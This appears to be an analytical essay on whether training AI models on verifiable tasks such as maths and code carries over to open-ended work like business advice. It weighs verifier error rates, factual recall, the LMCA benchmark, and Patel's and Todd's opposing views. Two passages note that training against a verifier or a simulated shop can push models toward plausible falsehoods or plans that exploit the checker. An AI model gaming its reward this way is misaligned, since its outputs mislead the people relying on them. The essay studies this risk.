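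Suppose 70% of a generator's answers are right and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones. If the verifier also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 87% of the answers it accepts will be right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, 73% of the answers it accepts will be right, barely better than the 70% without a verifier.

The models in this study are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the pattern agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that a fixed verifier helps less as the generator gets stronger, and it is another reason to keep training the verifier.

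Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions too. On maths problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two skills was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard problems about written passages, some verifiers did worse than guessing. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o helped little when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong.

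Larger models tend to be better at both solving problems and judging answers, so a correlation between the two skills across models does not show that teaching a model to solve problems will make it a better judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested this directly on proofs, and the copy of the model that they trained to solve problems became no better at checking proofs. Judging skill can also be limited to one kind of task. RARO's 7-billion-parameter critic helped choose between maths answers but not between poems.

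Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to any field where people can reliably define and check correctness, a condition that most business advice does not meet.

### Checking facts that change

A verifier of advice also needs to know facts, which reasoning skill does not supply. Davidson and colleagues found that models learning invented facts could confirm them before they could recall them. When the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to recall the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

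They then replaced the answers to some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check a statement, they often accepted the old answer as well as the new one, because the new training data contained no statement that the old one was false. A shop's verifier could fail in the same way. If it had learned that the rival across the road charged £9.50 and later that the price was £11, it might approve a report that used either figure.

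Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on facts that people have written about to different degrees: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those errors are independent, then in a dispute between two people, the model would accept only the correct score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one about 2% of the time. In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

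The models did best on facts that people had written about most, and never became reliable on lottery numbers from any year. Asking them to reason for longer didn't meaningfully change their overall accuracy, although it changed how readily they accepted a statement. So practice at maths would probably not help a verifier with facts that were rare in its training data, and most facts about one shop's customers are rarer still.

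The commercial models also had the replacement problem. They were worse at rejecting a false claim that a song held a chart position in a given week if the song had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was chosen at random. Training against a verifier pushes the generator towards plausible falsehoods, which are harder to reject than absurd ones.

### Judging arguments with no agreed conclusion

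Experts can assess the quality of some open-ended work without waiting for results. Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. LMCA, a benchmark from Redwood Research, uses such expert judgments to test how well models rate arguments. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the dataset contains 560 texts that take a position in areas such as decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs.

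A judge that rated every argument two points too high would still get a perfect correlation. That error would do no harm in GRPO, where adding a constant to all the rewards in a group has no effect. But the correlation covers arguments about many different texts, whereas in GRPO the judge has to rank several replies to the same request. A judge could rate arguments across texts well and still rank replies to one request poorly, much as the Qwen team's web-page judge ranked models accurately but often disagreed with people about individual pages.

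The ground truth is also uncertain. The dataset has 2,140 expert ratings, about 1.5 per argument, so many arguments were rated by only one person. Four to six people independently rated each argument in a validation set of roughly 50, then spent seven or eight hours in total discussing them, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

In another method from the post, a judge model receives a rubric and three arguments about the same text with their expert ratings, then rates a fourth argument written by another model. The post calls the judge's ratings "fairly accurate". Because the judge relies on expert ratings of very similar work, its accuracy is not evidence that practice on maths carries over. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether expert ratings can also train models to reason better about such subjects.

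### Patel's doubts about RLVR

These experiments are small compared with what AI companies are attempting. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes this plan in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). The companies hope that training on millions of verifiable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills, which an AI could use to run a business or advise a politician. Patel calls it an "open empirical question" whether RLVR generalises that well, and doubts it will be enough by itself.

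One reason is that a task has to be repeatable as well as verifiable, a property Patel calls "grindability". A thousand copies of a coding agent can attempt the same task in identical copies of the software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept testing the same checkout page. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI had been slower to master ordinary computer use than coding, even though anyone can check whether an order went through. Companies can build replicas of popular websites, but nobody can build a replica of an election, a court case or the shop owner's winter.

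Patel also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel argues that if skill does not carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to building a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into Amodei's remark, which was about the length of text a model handles rather than reinforcement learning.

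Patel credits RLVR with making agents competent enough to start real work, and he expects them to improve by learning on the job. In one version, a user gives a thumbs up or down after a week, and the model permanently keeps what it learned in the weeks that went well. For winter advice, the user would give that rating before most of the sales had happened, so they would still be rating a forecast.

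His more speculative proposal, which he calls "dreaming", is for an AI to build a simulation of the situation it is working in and practise there. This would make an explicit world model part of the training for open-ended work. It would also expose the agent to model exploitation. For example, a simulated shop with unrealistically loyal customers would reward plans that fail in a real shop.

### Todd's case that progress is broad

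The writer Benjamin Todd takes the more optimistic side. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at a task with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and gives examples from many fields:

- On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years, and would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued.
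- On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.
- On a test of research taste, models have become better at designing experiments that reach a result with less computation, with faster progress since the start of 2026.
- In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time.

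Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. But he thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, and that existing training methods therefore still work on less verifiable tasks, only more slowly. He also says that AI generalises from more verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones.

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

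This is compatible with Todd's view, because METR's result describes how good the models are and Todd is describing how fast they improve. A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can also hide improvement. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports an experiment in which 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce the same piece of research. Giving credit for partial success revealed a steady trend in what had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest models' attempts contained almost nothing that a check could have marked, and people might have concluded that the task was impossible to verify. That is only one task, but METR's designs could likewise have been getting closer to useful without any of them being judged useful.

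Todd and Patel are also partly discussing different tasks. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and a reader commenting on it expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the rest. Testing a lower candle price is one of these tasks, because it takes weeks of trading but produces sales figures. Most of Patel's examples are also of this kind. Judging a poem is different, because spending more money won't make readers agree about it.

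### Why overall progress cannot identify the cause

Even if Todd is right about the pace, Patel could be right about RLVR. GPT-6.2 may do better than GPT-5.4 on legal tasks because training on maths and code made it reason more carefully. But developers can also train a model directly on legal work, using rubrics or lawyers' examples, or start from a better base model trained on more legal text. They can let it reason for longer or give it better tools. All of these would raise the score, and comparing two finished products cannot separate their effects.

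Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat, never using an answer key to supply its reward, and this training improved its maths and coding as well as its conversation. Someone who saw only the improvements might well conclude that training on maths had made the model better at conversation. They could learn that the reverse had happened only from the experiment's records of prompts and rewards.

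A benchmark for a hard-to-check task needs some way of scoring it, such as by collecting expert ratings, and developers can then use similar ratings for training. Progress on the benchmark may therefore show that people have made the task more checkable. That would support Todd's claim that verifiability is a matter of degree, but it would not show whether skill carries over without such ratings.

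Slow progress is just as ambiguous. Models may lag at designing evaluations because RLVR does not generalise that far, or because developers have made little effort to train them for it. Patel's own example of computer use shows that progress can be slow even where success is easy to verify.

To isolate the effect of RLVR, a company would have to train two copies of the same model with equal computation, giving only one of them checkable tasks, and then compare them on open-ended work that neither had practised. To test business advice, it could randomly assign several hundred similar shops to one copy or the other and compare the two groups' profits after the winter. Differences in weather and competition would largely average out across that many shops. The results would take a season to arrive, and the company would probably have released a newer model by then.
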